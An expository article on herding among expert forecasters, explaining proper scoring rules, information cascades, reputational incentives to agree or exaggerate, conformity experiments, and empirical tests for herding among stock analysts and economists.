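# Herding among expert forecasters and commentators, and whether rewards can bring out private belief

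## How can an expert's report differ from what she believes?

Governments, investors and newspapers ask experts to give numerical estimates of uncertain events. Analysts forecast company earnings, economists forecast inflation, pollsters estimate vote shares, and scientists on advisory panels judge risks. Most can read their colleagues' published estimates, or make a fair guess at them, before giving their own, and may then shift their own towards the group or away from it. Economists call the shift towards the group herding. Together with statisticians and computer scientists, they have also designed payments meant to give each expert a reason to report what she believes.

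Suppose a finance ministry asks a panel for the probability that a certain bank will fail within a year. One member believes it is 30% and expects the panel to average 10%. The 30% is her private belief, the probability she holds given all her information, including what she has learned from other people. The number she hands in is her report, which may differ from her belief. The panel's consensus is the mean, median or most common report, and her expected consensus is her guess at that figure, here 10%. If she reports 15%, she is herding, because she has shifted her report from her belief towards the consensus. If she reports 50% to get noticed, she is anti-herding, or exaggerating.

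*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses "private belief" more narrowly, to mean the belief a person would form from her own evidence alone. The wider sense, which includes what she has learned from others, is the useful one for questions of honesty, because an expert who has learned from her colleagues and reports what she now thinks is not misreporting anything.

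### What she earns by reporting her belief

Whether she reports 30% depends partly on how she is rewarded for it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that a weather forecaster who knows how his office will grade him may find it easier to work out which forecast will score well than to predict the weather. Brier called this "hedging" or "playing the system", and proposed a score under which the forecaster would gain nothing by it.

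For a yes-or-no event the score is a squared error. Write p for the reported probability and y for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's loss is (p − y)², so lower is better. The panel member does not know y, but she believes it will be 1 with probability 0.3, and from that she can calculate the loss to expect from any report:

expected loss = 0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

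If she reports 30%, this comes to 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. If she reports the 10% she expects from her colleagues, it comes to 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. She does better with 30%, and no other number beats it. To see why, write q for her belief and rearrange:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The q(1 − q) part reflects her own uncertainty about the bank, and she can do nothing about it. The (p − q)² part is the squared distance between her report and her belief, and it vanishes only when the two are equal. Her colleagues' opinions appear nowhere in the formula. (Brier's original version adds up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles everything. His own example, a steady 30% forecast over ten occasions with rain on three of them, scores 0.42.)

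Statisticians call a score with this property proper. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. The quadratic score is one of many proper scores. Another is the logarithmic score, under which the forecaster loses −log of the probability she gave to whatever happened. With natural logarithms, the panel member should expect to lose 0.61 by reporting 30% and 0.76 by reporting 10%. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open scores its users with the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, and that Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

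Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty is the distance between p and y, rather than the square of that distance. An expert who believes there is a 30% chance of failure then has an expected loss of 0.3 × (1 − p) + 0.7 × p, or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest at p = 0. She would do best to tell the ministry there is no chance of failure.

Offerman and colleagues (2009) point out in *A truth serum for non-Bayesians* that traditional proper scoring rules reliably elicit true beliefs only from people who maximise expected value. Someone who dislikes risk may report a probability closer to 50% than she believes, to limit her worst possible loss. A modest wish to please the chairman could also outweigh the penalty for a small misreport, since reporting 25% instead of 30% adds only 0.0025 to the panel member's expected loss.

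### What she earns by agreeing

Suppose the ministry now pays her for closeness to the panel average. Her loss is (p − m)², where m is the average of the other members' reports. She is unsure of m but expects it to be 0.1, so her expected loss is (p − 0.1)² plus a constant that reflects her uncertainty. She minimizes this by reporting 10%. Including her own report in the average would not change her best report, because it shrinks every distance by the same proportion. Her opinion of the bank now matters only to the extent that it helps her predict her colleagues' reports.

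| Report | Expected loss, scored on the outcome | Expected loss, scored on the panel average (constant left out) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.16 |

If the ministry gave the two scores equal weight, she would do best by reporting 20%, which is neither what she believes nor what she expects the panel to say.

Few experts work under a contract like this, but a career can have a similar effect. In *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sorensen (2013) describe forecasters who want to look well informed and so move their forecasts towards the established consensus, to avoid bad publicity if they turn out wrong. Forecasters can also benefit from exaggerating how far they differ from the consensus when the most accurate forecaster gets most of the attention, because one who wins with an unusual forecast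 shares that attention with fewer people.

### Four reasons why experts agree

Suppose the ministry receives ten reports, all close to 10%. It would be a mistake to conclude from this alone that anybody has herded.

Experts may agree because they have read the same things. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2008), in *Thought and Behavior Contagion in Capital Markets*, distinguish this from herding and call it "mere clustering": people act alike because the same outside factor influences each of them separately. This probably explains a large part of the agreement among specialists. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between two judges as a function of five quantities, and found that the correlation among the cues, the pieces of evidence on which the judges rely, plays a central role. For example, two doctors who never meet will tend to agree if the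 symptoms they look at tend to occur together.

Experts may also have learned from one another, which theorists describe using signals, meaning pieces of evidence. Everyone on the panel has read the bank's accounts, so the accounts are a public signal. Suppose anyone reading them would put the chance of failure at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. One member has also talked to a former auditor, and what she heard is a private signal. She thinks she would be a little under four times as likely to hear it if the bank is going to fail as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, she multiplies the odds by that ratio and gets 3 to 7, or 30%. This is one way she could believe 30% and still expect 10% from colleagues who have only the accounts.

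Then she learns that a colleague has private sources too, which are independent of hers and reassure him as much as hers alarmed her. His evidence alone would put him at about 3%. If she trusts him as much as herself, the two private signals cancel and she should go back to 10%. Her belief has changed, so a report of 10% is now honest, and it is also her best report under the Brier score. Economists call this informational herding.

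How much a colleague's opinion should change hers depends on where he got it. If he had been at 30% because of a separate, equally alarming source, she should have risen to about 62%, higher than either of them started. If he had heard the same story from the same auditor, she should have stayed at 30%. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates this with medical tests. If test B tends to give a false positive when test A does, a patient who treats the two as independent evidence will change his mind too much.

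These calculations also assume a common prior, meaning that the two experts held the same probabilities before receiving their private signals. Any later disagreement must then come from different information, and they would agree if they pooled their evidence. This assumption is convenient but often doubtful, because experts trained in different schools can interpret the same accounts differently. A colleague's 3% may then reflect his outlook more than any fact she lacks. Much of the theory of rewards for honesty, including several schemes for questions with no known answer, still relies on a common prior.

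Some experimental evidence supports listening to others. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* describes two online estimation games in which players could revise their answers over several rounds. Players who gave more weight to the group's average tended to improve more between the first and second rounds, with correlations of 0.41 in one game and 0.22 in the other. The group's average was more accurate than the typical individual in these games, so following it helped, though it would not on every question.

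That leaves deliberate shading and social pressure. An expert who shades might believe 30% but report 15% because she expects to gain money or reputation. An expert under pressure does the same because dissent is unpleasant or dangerous. Hirshleifer and Teoh list "sanctions upon deviants" among the sources of convergence, and give the example of a dictatorship punishing its critics. The two overlap. A panel member who shades her report because she fears she won't be invited back is both responding to a sanction and protecting her career.

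The ministry still finds out what its experts think when they share evidence or learn from one another. With learning, though, it may no longer see the separate pieces of evidence behind their beliefs. In the extreme case, an information cascade, people copy earlier choices and never reveal their own signals. Only shading and pressure make reports differ from beliefs. The reports can look identical in all four cases.

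### When everyone anticipates everyone else

The panel member's best report depends on what her colleagues report, and theirs depends on what she reports. Theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no participant gains by changing only her own. Suppose the ministry pays all ten members for closeness to the average, and all ten privately believe 30% but expect the others to say 10%. Each reports 10%, so the average is 10%, and no member would have earned more by changing only her own report. The panel unanimously reports a figure that none of its members believes. If they had all expected the others to say 60%, all reporting 60% would also have been an equilibrium.

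Honest forecasting can fail to be an equilibrium even when nobody rewards agreement. Marinovic and colleagues consider a forecaster whose clients are trying to judge how good her private information is. Suppose public information points to economic growth of 2%, her private signal points to 4%, and she trusts them equally, so her honest forecast is 3%. Clients who take that forecast at face value can infer that her signal was 4%. But she expects growth of 3%, so she expects that signal to prove a full point too high, and would rather have clients think it was 3%. An honest forecaster with a 3% signal would announce 2.5%, so she announces 2.5%. Once clients understand this, they stop taking forecasts at face value. In the equilibrium that Marinovic and colleagues describe, she can credibly convey whether her signal was above or below the public information, but not by how much.

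### Why averages suffer

Organisations that consult several experts often average the answers, in the hope that one expert's mistakes will offset another's. This works to the extent that the mistakes are separate. Take n unbiased experts whose errors have the same variance σ², with a correlation of ρ between any two of them. The variance of the error in their average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Adding experts shrinks the (1 − ρ)/n part but leaves ρ unchanged. With a correlation of 0.3, the average of ten experts is as precise as that of 2.7 independent ones. A hundred experts are equivalent to 3.26, and no panel, however large, is equivalent to more than 3.33. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived bounds of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and found that dependence can have a remarkably large effect on precision. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the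 Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* explains that experts with highly correlated errors tend to land on the same side of the truth, so averaging cancels little of their error.

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even when everyone reports honestly. In the growth example, suppose growth will be 4%. A large group of forecasters all see the public figure of 2%, and each also has a private signal. These signals scatter around 4%. Each forecaster honestly reports the midpoint of the public figure and her own signal, so the average forecast is 3%. Averaging their private signals would have given 4%, but every forecast includes the same stale public figure, so averaging the forecasts doesn't remove its effect.

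As a remedy, Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, propose asking each person for her own best judgment and, separately, for the average she expects from everyone else. In the growth example, answers to the second question would average 2.5%, because each forecaster expects the others to have relied on the public figure too. An analyst who knows that the forecasters weigh public and private evidence equally can combine the 3% and the 2.5% to recover both the public figure of 2% and the 4% indicated by their private evidence.

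Herding makes the problem worse, because when forecasters shade their reports towards a common figure, the reports share any error in that figure. The effect of honest learning is less clear. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, exchanging estimates improved both individual and group accuracy in some experiments, but produced bias and herding in others. Both results are plausible, because an expert who listens to her colleagues will often end up closer to the truth, though her remaining errors will look more like theirs.

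## Why would a well-informed expert follow the majority?

Majorities are often right, so an expert has good reason to join one even when her own evidence points the other way. But when everyone reasons like this, a large majority can form on very little evidence. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes a hundred people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes to A. The second person can infer that tip from the choice. It cancels her own, which favours B, so she relies on the 51% and goes to A too. She would have gone there whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All hundred end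 up in A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, independently modelled the same process and named it an informational cascade, which occurs when a person's choice no longer depends on her private signal. In one of their examples, a journal referee who hears that another journal has already rejected a paper should lean towards rejecting it, and a third referee who hears of two rejections should lean further towards rejection, so a good paper may never be published.

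### A cascade, step by step

Suppose the finance ministry asks the members of its panel to say publicly, one at a time, whether a certain bank will fail or survive. The public evidence is evenly balanced. Each member has a private signal that is right 70% of the time, and the signals' errors are independent. Every member wants to be right, and one who finds the two answers equally likely follows her own signal.

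Anna speaks first. Her signal points to failure, which makes the odds of failure 7 to 3, so she says "fail". Beth can infer Anna's signal from her answer. If Beth's signal agrees, the odds rise to 49 to 9 and she also says "fail". If it disagrees, the two signals cancel, and Beth follows her own and says "survive". Either way, Beth's answer reveals her signal.

Carl speaks third. If Anna and Beth have both said "fail", the odds of failure are 49 to 9 before he considers his own signal. A signal for survival would only bring them down to 7 to 3, so he says "fail" whatever he has seen. The fourth member knows this and learns nothing from Carl's answer. She is therefore in the same position as Carl and also says "fail" whatever she has seen, as does everyone after her.

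If Anna and Beth disagree, their signals cancel and Carl is in the position Anna started from. The panel therefore works through its members in pairs until a pair agrees. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.49, both are wrong with probability 0.09, and they split with probability 0.42. The probability that the first matching pair is wrong is

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.155

or about 16%. Adding members to the end of the line does nothing to reduce it. If eleven members wrote down their answers separately, by contrast, the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time, and a larger panel would do better still. The cascade is about as reliable as a majority vote of five independent experts, even if a thousand people have joined it.

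An onlooker could easily overestimate the odds of failure. If twelve members in a row say "fail" and the minister thinks each relied on a separate signal, he will put the odds at about 26,000 to 1, but the correct odds are still 49 to 9.

Carl honestly reports that he thinks failure is more likely, so this is informational herding. His choice hurts the people after him, who would have benefited from knowing his signal. Banerjee calls this a "herd externality" and shows that people who did not yet know their place in line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices.

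The outcome also depends on what people do when they are undecided. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch assumed that they toss a coin. Beth may then have said "fail" only because of the coin, but Carl still does best to follow her. If each person's signal is right 70% of the time, the eventual cascade is wrong about 25% of the time. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that a little overconfidence would help. If Beth slightly overrates her own signal, she will follow it instead of tossing a coin, and everyone after her will have better information.

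### What prevents or breaks a cascade

Conformity has other causes, including punishment for dissent and a preference for doing what others do. Bikhchandani and colleagues argue that conformity from these causes grows harder to shift the longer it lasts. A cascade stays fragile, because one new public signal can be enough to break it. Suppose twelve members have said "fail", and the ministry then publishes a signal for survival that is as reliable as any member's private signal. The odds of failure drop from 49:9 to 7:3. If the next member's private signal also points to survival, she is undecided, follows her signal and says "survive".

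Extra information at the start can make the panel's verdict less accurate. Suppose Anna's signal is right 71% of the time and everyone knows it. Beth and everyone else should then defer to her even when their own signals conflict with hers. The verdict depends on one signal and is wrong 29% of the time, nearly twice as often as when all the signals were equally good. The ministry would cause the same problem by publishing a 71% signal of its own before anyone spoke. One precaution is to let the most respected members speak last. According to Bikhchandani and colleagues, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from least to most senior, and some courts still do, including those of the US Navy.

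Another remedy is to ask each member for a probability rather than a verdict. Carl would then report a 70% chance of failure if his signal pointed to survival and 93% if it pointed to failure, so the next member could tell which signal he had seen. Every report would reveal its author's signal, so the eleventh member's probability would take account of all eleven signals.

A few extra options may not be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider a case in which each person's loss is the squared distance between their answer and the truth, as under the Brier score. Suppose the ministry accepts only 0%, 50% and 100%, and Anna believes 70%. Her expected loss is 0.30 if she says 100% and 0.25 if she says 50%, so she says 50%. She would also have said 50% if her signal had pointed to survival, so nobody learns anything from her answer, and the whole panel settles on 50%. The panel's expected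 loss is 0.25, compared with 0.16 if it had only two options. With five evenly spaced options, the eventual loss falls below 0.04. But when signals are right only 51% of the time, everyone still chooses the middle option even when there are 49 options.

Herding depends on how answers are rewarded as well as on the scale. Banerjee's formal model lets people choose any point on a line, yet herds still form on wrong points because only the exact right point earns anything. Someone who moves slightly away from a predecessor's choice to reflect her own signal loses the reward if the predecessor was right, and gains nothing for being close. The Brier score, by contrast, rewards such small adjustments.

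Smith and Sørensen (2000), as reported by Bikhchandani and colleagues, show that people also eventually settle on the right answer if private signals are sometimes strong enough to overturn any weight of earlier opinion. This may take an extremely long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that, in practice, nobody can tell whether such signals are very rare or do not exist.

### Do people really fall into cascades?

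Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the theory with a game. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and another urn held one "a" and two "b". The experimenters picked an urn at random. Each player in turn drew a ball in private, put it back, and guessed aloud which urn it had come from, earning two dollars for a correct guess. A single draw pointed to the right urn two times in three. In 56 rounds, the earlier guesses gave a player good reason to disregard her own draw, and cascades formed in 41 of them.

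The players did not need Bayes' rule to behave like this. When the two urns mirror each other, someone who counts the earlier guesses, adds her own draw and picks the urn with the larger total will make much the same choices. The game still shows that ordinary people will often abandon private evidence when a few others have guessed the other way, even when nobody's approval is at stake.

Professional experience seems to help somewhat. Alevy, Haigh and List (2007) ran a similar game with Chicago Board of Trade traders and with students, and collected more than 1,500 decisions. The professionals were better at judging how much information the earlier choices contained, and they joined fewer mistaken cascades, though they still joined some. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that finance professionals will follow other people's wrong choices over their own signals.

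Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, found that following too little is the more common mistake. He pooled data from 13 cascade experiments and calculated which choice would have paid best on average in each situation, given how the earlier players had actually behaved. When going against their own signal would have paid best, players earned 53% of the possible payoff, compared with about 50% from choosing at random. On average, they gave up their own signal only when the odds against it passed about 2 to 1, although they should have done so at anything worse than even odds. In the ministry example, the odds against Carl's dissenting signal are 7 to 3, so a typical laboratory player would only just follow the majority.

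This stubbornness costs the player money, but it leaves more information for everyone who comes later. It also makes a pure cascade a doubtful explanation for very long runs of agreement among experts. The games probably make following look easier than it is, because the players knew exactly how reliable each signal was, while an economist who hears a colleague's forecast has to guess how reliable it is.

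### When agreement looks like ability

An expert with a career to think about wants to look capable as well as be right, and her employer has to judge her ability from her record. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers in this position may copy one another's decisions and ignore substantial private information. This is rational for the managers, although it is wasteful for society.

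In their model, some managers are "smart" and receive informative signals, while others are "dumb" and receive noise. No manager knows which type she is. The crucial assumption is that smart managers' signals are correlated. Moreno de Barreda's lecture slides *Reputational Herding* (2011) describe this as "Smart agents observe a piece of the same truth". For example, two smart managers looking at the same bank will tend to notice the same clue, and if it is misleading, both will be misled.

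Suppose half the ministry's advisers are able and receive signals that are right 90% of the time, while the other half receive signals no better than a coin toss. An adviser picked at random is then right 70% of the time, as before. Two able advisers always receive the same signal. Anna speaks first and Beth second. Once the bank's fate is known, the ministry revises its estimate of the chance that each of them is able. Each adviser cares only about the ministry's estimate of her own ability.

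The public evidence puts the chance that the bank will fail at 40%. Anna's signal points to failure, which raises her estimate to 61%, and she says "fail". Beth's signal points to survival and cancels Anna's, so Beth's estimate returns to 40% and she thinks the bank will probably survive. If the ministry takes both answers at face value, it will estimate the chance that Beth is able as follows.

| Beth's answer | If the bank fails | If the bank survives | What Beth expects |
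|---|---|---|---|
| "Fail", like Anna | 66% | 33% | 46% |
| "Survive" | 7% | 60% | 39% |

Beth does better to say "fail", against her own belief, because the ministry judges her less harshly for being wrong with Anna than for being wrong alone. If the bank survives after both advisers said "fail", the ministry allows that two able people may have been misled together, and the chance that Beth is able falls only to 33%. If the bank fails after Beth alone said "survive", that chance falls to 7%, because an able Beth would have seen what an able Anna saw. Economists call this milder judgment of shared mistakes "sharing the blame". Being right alone brings no comparable advantage, since the chance that Beth is able is then 60%, slightly less than the 66% if she and Anna are both right.

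Beth would copy Anna's "fail" if she put the chance of failure above about 31%. This is herding in the strict sense, because her report differs from her belief. Once the ministry understands her incentives, it knows she would have said "fail" whatever her signal, so it learns nothing about the bank from her answer and its estimate of her ability stays at 50%. She still has no reason to dissent if the ministry would take dissent as a sign that her signal differed from Anna's, because her expected standing would then fall to 39%.

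### Does the argument need correlated signals?

Scharfstein and Stein thought their result depended on the correlation. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that it usually doesn't. If able advisers' signals are independent, the ministry can judge Beth on her record alone. With the numbers above, it would give her a 64% chance of being able if she was right and 17% if she was wrong, so she does best to give whichever answer she thinks more likely. When the public evidence puts failure at 40%, she says "survive", which is what she believes.

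Suppose the public evidence puts failure at 60%. If Anna says "fail" and Beth's signal points to survival, the two cancel and Beth still puts failure at 60%. "Fail" is then the better bet for her reputation, and it would be better still if her signal agreed with Anna's, so her answer no longer depends on her signal. Scharfstein and Stein missed this because their assumptions correspond here to public evidence that puts failure at exactly 50%, where Beth is indifferent between the two answers. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that even if this balance holds for the first speaker, it cannot hold for the second, who has heard the first. They also construct a case with balanced evidence and independent signals in which the second expert still herds, because experts sometimes receive an uninformative signal.

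Moreno de Barreda ends the slides by asking whether this is really herding. When the question is yes-or-no, the two possible errors are equally serious and the signals are independent, Beth behaves exactly as she would in an ordinary cascade, saying "fail" and believing it. Concern for reputation does damage when one error is more serious than the other. For example, a project with a 60% chance of earning 1 million and a 40% chance of losing 2 million loses 200,000 on average, so an owner with all the information would refuse it. But a manager who wants to have predicted the outcome correctly will recommend it, because success is more likely.

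### Experts who know how good they are

The incentives change when experts know their own ability. *Analyst Forecasts and Herding Behavior* (Trueman, 1994) models stock analysts whose pay depends on how able their clients think they are. The analysts tend to release forecasts closer to the earnings people already expected than their information justifies. They also release forecasts similar to those other analysts have already announced, and weak analysts do this to resemble strong ones.

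Ottaviani and Sørensen use a simpler version to show that self-knowledge can also push experts away from the consensus. It has one adviser, who knows whether she is able, and public evidence that puts the chance of failure at 60%. An able adviser reports her signal. A weak adviser knows her signal is worthless, so she still puts failure at 60% and, if honest, would always say "fail". But if every weak adviser did that, only able ones would ever say "survive", and anyone who said it would look able even if she turned out to be wrong. Weak advisers would therefore start to bluff. With the numbers used so far, they end up saying "fail" about 63% of the time and "survive" about 37%, although they know nothing that could justify "survive". This anti-herding comes from the same wish to look able that made Beth copy Anna.

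Most experts presumably have some idea of their own ability without being certain of it. In the version with correlated signals and balanced public evidence, where half of all advisers are able, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that the second adviser follows the first if the more promising advisers are less than two-thirds sure of their ability. Above that threshold, promising advisers contradict the first adviser when their signals differ, and some unpromising ones do the same as a bluff. A more recent model, in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding*, likewise predicts that experts with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their signals more and a bad outcome would harm them less. It also predicts more herding when experts' information is highly correlated, which would help distinguish reputational from informational herding.

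### Why a precise report may not be believable

So far each adviser has had only two possible answers. A finer scale of answers prevents cascades among advisers who want to be right, but if they want to look able, clients cannot take their exact answers at face value, as with the growth forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed this problem in *Reputational Cheap Talk* (2006).

That forecaster moved her forecast towards the public estimate to make her signal look more accurate. Her clients can't solve the problem by correcting for a shift of known size, because she would then have a reason to move her forecast further. A forecaster avoids this temptation only if her signal happens to equal the public estimate.

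The expert can still credibly say whether her signal was above or below the public estimate, because lying about that would take a big lie. She would gladly report a 4% signal as 3%, but she would not gain by claiming that it was below the public figure of 2%. Her clients understand what the rough statement means, so they are not fooled on average, but they lose the detail she could have given if she had no reputation to protect.

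Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2023) tested this theory in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. In their game, a reporter receives private information about an unknown state and sends a message to an evaluator, who then learns the true state and judges how well informed the reporter was. The experimenters varied how uncertain the state was at the start. The theory predicts more honesty when the state is more uncertain, because when one outcome is already likely, a reporter whose information points to the other has a strong incentive to hide it. Reporters were more honest when the state was more uncertain, but they also often misreported when honesty could have been an equilibrium.

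The evaluators did worse. They reacted more strongly to accuracy in the conditions where reporters were more likely to misreport. They should have discounted it there, because an accurate message is weaker evidence of ability when reporters tend to say whatever is most likely. In a simpler version with computerised evaluators, reporters learned to respond well to the way they were judged. They became truthful when the state was highly uncertain and the evaluator treated messages as truthful. The experiment supports the theory's account of the incentive to misreport, but gives little reason to trust that employers or clients will recognise misreporting.

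### Should an expert see a colleague's forecast before revising hers?

Many panels collect opinions in two rounds and show members one another's answers in between. Lukyanov (*Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision*, 2026) asks whether this is wise when experts care about their reputations. In the model, two experts each receive a private signal and report, then receive another signal and report again. Each knows her own ability. After the first round, a platform may show one of them what the other reported. A decision maker sees all the reports at the end.

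In this model, an expert may be tempted to stand by her first answer. An able expert follows the new signal when it contradicts the old one, so changing one's mind doesn't in itself make an expert look bad. But a less able expert may gain by repeating her first answer, especially if she thinks it will turn out to be right. Hearing that a colleague agrees makes her more confident that it will, which can be enough to make her leave her new evidence out of her report.

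Lukyanov finds that, under certain conditions, the most accurate policy is to reveal some agreements and no disagreements before the revision. If the expert hears nothing, she can then infer that her colleague is more likely to disagree. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he agrees or disagrees, and the platform reveals a randomly chosen half of all agreements. If she hears nothing, the chance that he disagrees rises to two thirds. The platform should reveal just enough agreements to make a less able expert willing to report conflicting evidence when she hears nothing. With two colleagues, the platform doesn't need to select agreements at random, because it can send confirmation only when both agree with her.

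In one illustrative case, the best policy produces about three more correct decisions per thousand than showing the expert everything. That might matter to a platform that handles thousands of questions, but would matter little to a ministry assessing one bank. Within the range where selective feedback is best if both kinds of error are equally bad, complete secrecy beats it if missing a real danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The model also has another equilibrium in which both experts answer at random and the evaluator ignores them, so the feedback policy makes no difference. A small reward for accuracy rules out this equilibrium but may leave another in which both experts always repeat their first answers.

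### Agreeing when nothing is at stake

People also conform when they have nothing to learn from the group and no career to protect. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. People who answered alone almost never got it wrong. In the group sessions, all but one of the students were working for Asch, and on certain trials those working for him all gave the same wrong answer. On those trials, the real participants gave that answer too about 37% of the time, although roughly a quarter never did.

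Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The Power of Social Influence*, repeated the experiment with 210 participants, using five confederates in each group, and found an error rate of 33%. Paying people for correct answers lowered the rate to 25%, which left most of the effect in place. Using the same method, they found 38% conformity on political statements, where there was no correct answer to pay for.

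Asch's participants were students judging lines in front of strangers, and an expert defending a considered view may well be less likely to give way. She may also have more to lose by disagreeing, since she will have to work with her colleagues again. Asch found that when one other person in the room gave the right answer, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often.

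## Do professional forecasters herd?

Experts who have read the same figures tend to agree even without herding, so a tight cluster of forecasts doesn't prove that they herd. Nor does a shared mistake. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that nearly everyone, from superforecasters to AI researchers, had underestimated AI progress over 18 months, but each of them could have made that mistake independently by expecting a recent acceleration to fade.

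Researchers have therefore looked for patterns that herding would produce but shared information would not. They have mostly studied stock analysts and economists, who repeatedly forecast the same quantities and whose forecasts can later be checked against the actual figures.

### Why distance from the consensus is a poor guide

Several early studies measured how far each forecast lay from the consensus and treated forecasters who stayed close as herders. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones. Inexperienced analysts were also more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy, which gave them a reason to stay close. Clement and Tse (2005) found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had more experience, a better record of accuracy and a larger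 employer. Analysts who followed many industries were less likely to do so. Lamont (2002) found that economists' forecasts also became more extreme as the economists grew older and better established.

These results fit the reputational models, in which an expert without an established name has the most to lose by being wrong alone. But inexperienced forecasters might also stay close to the consensus because they have little private information, in which case an honest forecast should be near the consensus. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, points out that Lamont tested whether forecasters' behaviour changed over their careers, not whether they gave other people's forecasts too much weight.

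Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information*, show how badly distance can mislead. In their model, an analyst combines a private signal, y, with the consensus, c:

forecast = k × y + (1 − k) × c

One particular weight, h, gives the most accurate forecast, and it is higher when the private signal is more reliable. An analyst who uses a k below h is herding, and one who uses a k above h is exaggerating. The average squared distance between her forecast and the consensus is

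h × (k/h)² × (variance of the consensus's error)

so it depends on how good her information is as well as on how she uses it.

Suppose the consensus for a company's earnings per share is typically off by 10 cents. A skilled analyst has a signal as reliable as the consensus, so she should give it half the weight, but she herds and gives it 40%. A weak analyst has a signal that deserves only 10% of the weight, but he exaggerates and gives it 15%. The skilled analyst's forecasts will typically lie 5.7 cents from the consensus, and the weak analyst's will lie 4.7 cents from it. A researcher who judged herding by distance from the consensus would wrongly conclude that the weak analyst was the one herding.

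### Using the outcome to detect herding

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, proposed a test that avoids this problem by using actual earnings. Suppose the consensus forecast is $1.00 a share, and an analyst privately thinks earnings are equally likely to come in above or below $1.20. If she reports $1.20, she will overshoot half the time. If she herds and reports $1.10, which is still above the consensus, earnings will probably exceed her forecast. If she exaggerates and reports $1.30, earnings will probably fall short of it. If her uncertainty is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 cents, the chance is about 69% in each of the last two cases.

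| Report | What she is doing | Chance that the report overshoots earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $1.10 | Herding | 31% |
| $1.20 | Reporting her belief | 50% |
| $1.30 | Anti-herding | 69% |

Likewise, herding makes an analyst who is gloomier than the consensus less likely to undershoot the outcome. The test therefore measures the share of forecasts above the consensus that overshot the outcome and the share of forecasts below the consensus that undershot it. The average of the two shares, called S, should be about one half if analysts report their beliefs, lower if they herd and higher if they anti-herd.

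Shared information doesn't distort S, because an honest forecast should be equally likely to prove too high or too low whatever information went into it. Averaging the two shares also protects the test against surprises that hit a whole industry. If an unexpected recession lowers every company's earnings, so that 70% of honest forecasts overshoot, the first share rises to 70% and the second falls to 30%, but S is still one half.

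The test needs many forecasts. With 100 on each side of the consensus, S has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With ten on each side, it is 11 points, so an S of 60% for a single analyst means very little.

When Bernhardt and colleagues applied the test to stock analysts, they found the opposite of herding. Forecasts above the consensus tended to overshoot actual earnings, and forecasts below it tended to undershoot them. *Do German security analysts herd?* found the same in Germany between 1994 and 2005, where about 60% of forecasts were either above both the consensus and actual earnings or below both.

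### Good news and bad news

Chen and Jiang ran a similar test on almost 1.37 million earnings forecasts that 5,306 analysts issued between 1985 and 2001. Overall, 50.6% of the forecasts fell on the same side of actual earnings as of the consensus, close to the 50% expected from honest forecasts. But forecasts above the consensus overshot earnings 67.4% of the time, while those below it undershot only 41.2% of the time. Bernhardt and colleagues calculate S as the simple average of these two shares, which here is 54%, a mild sign of anti-herding.

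The errors also grew with distance from the consensus. Each extra ten cents of distance came with about 7.5 cents of extra overestimate among forecasts above the consensus and about 1.4 cents among those below it, so the low forecasts were not low enough. If analysts had added the same amount of optimism to every forecast, their errors would not have grown with distance. They seem to have exaggerated good news and played down bad news.

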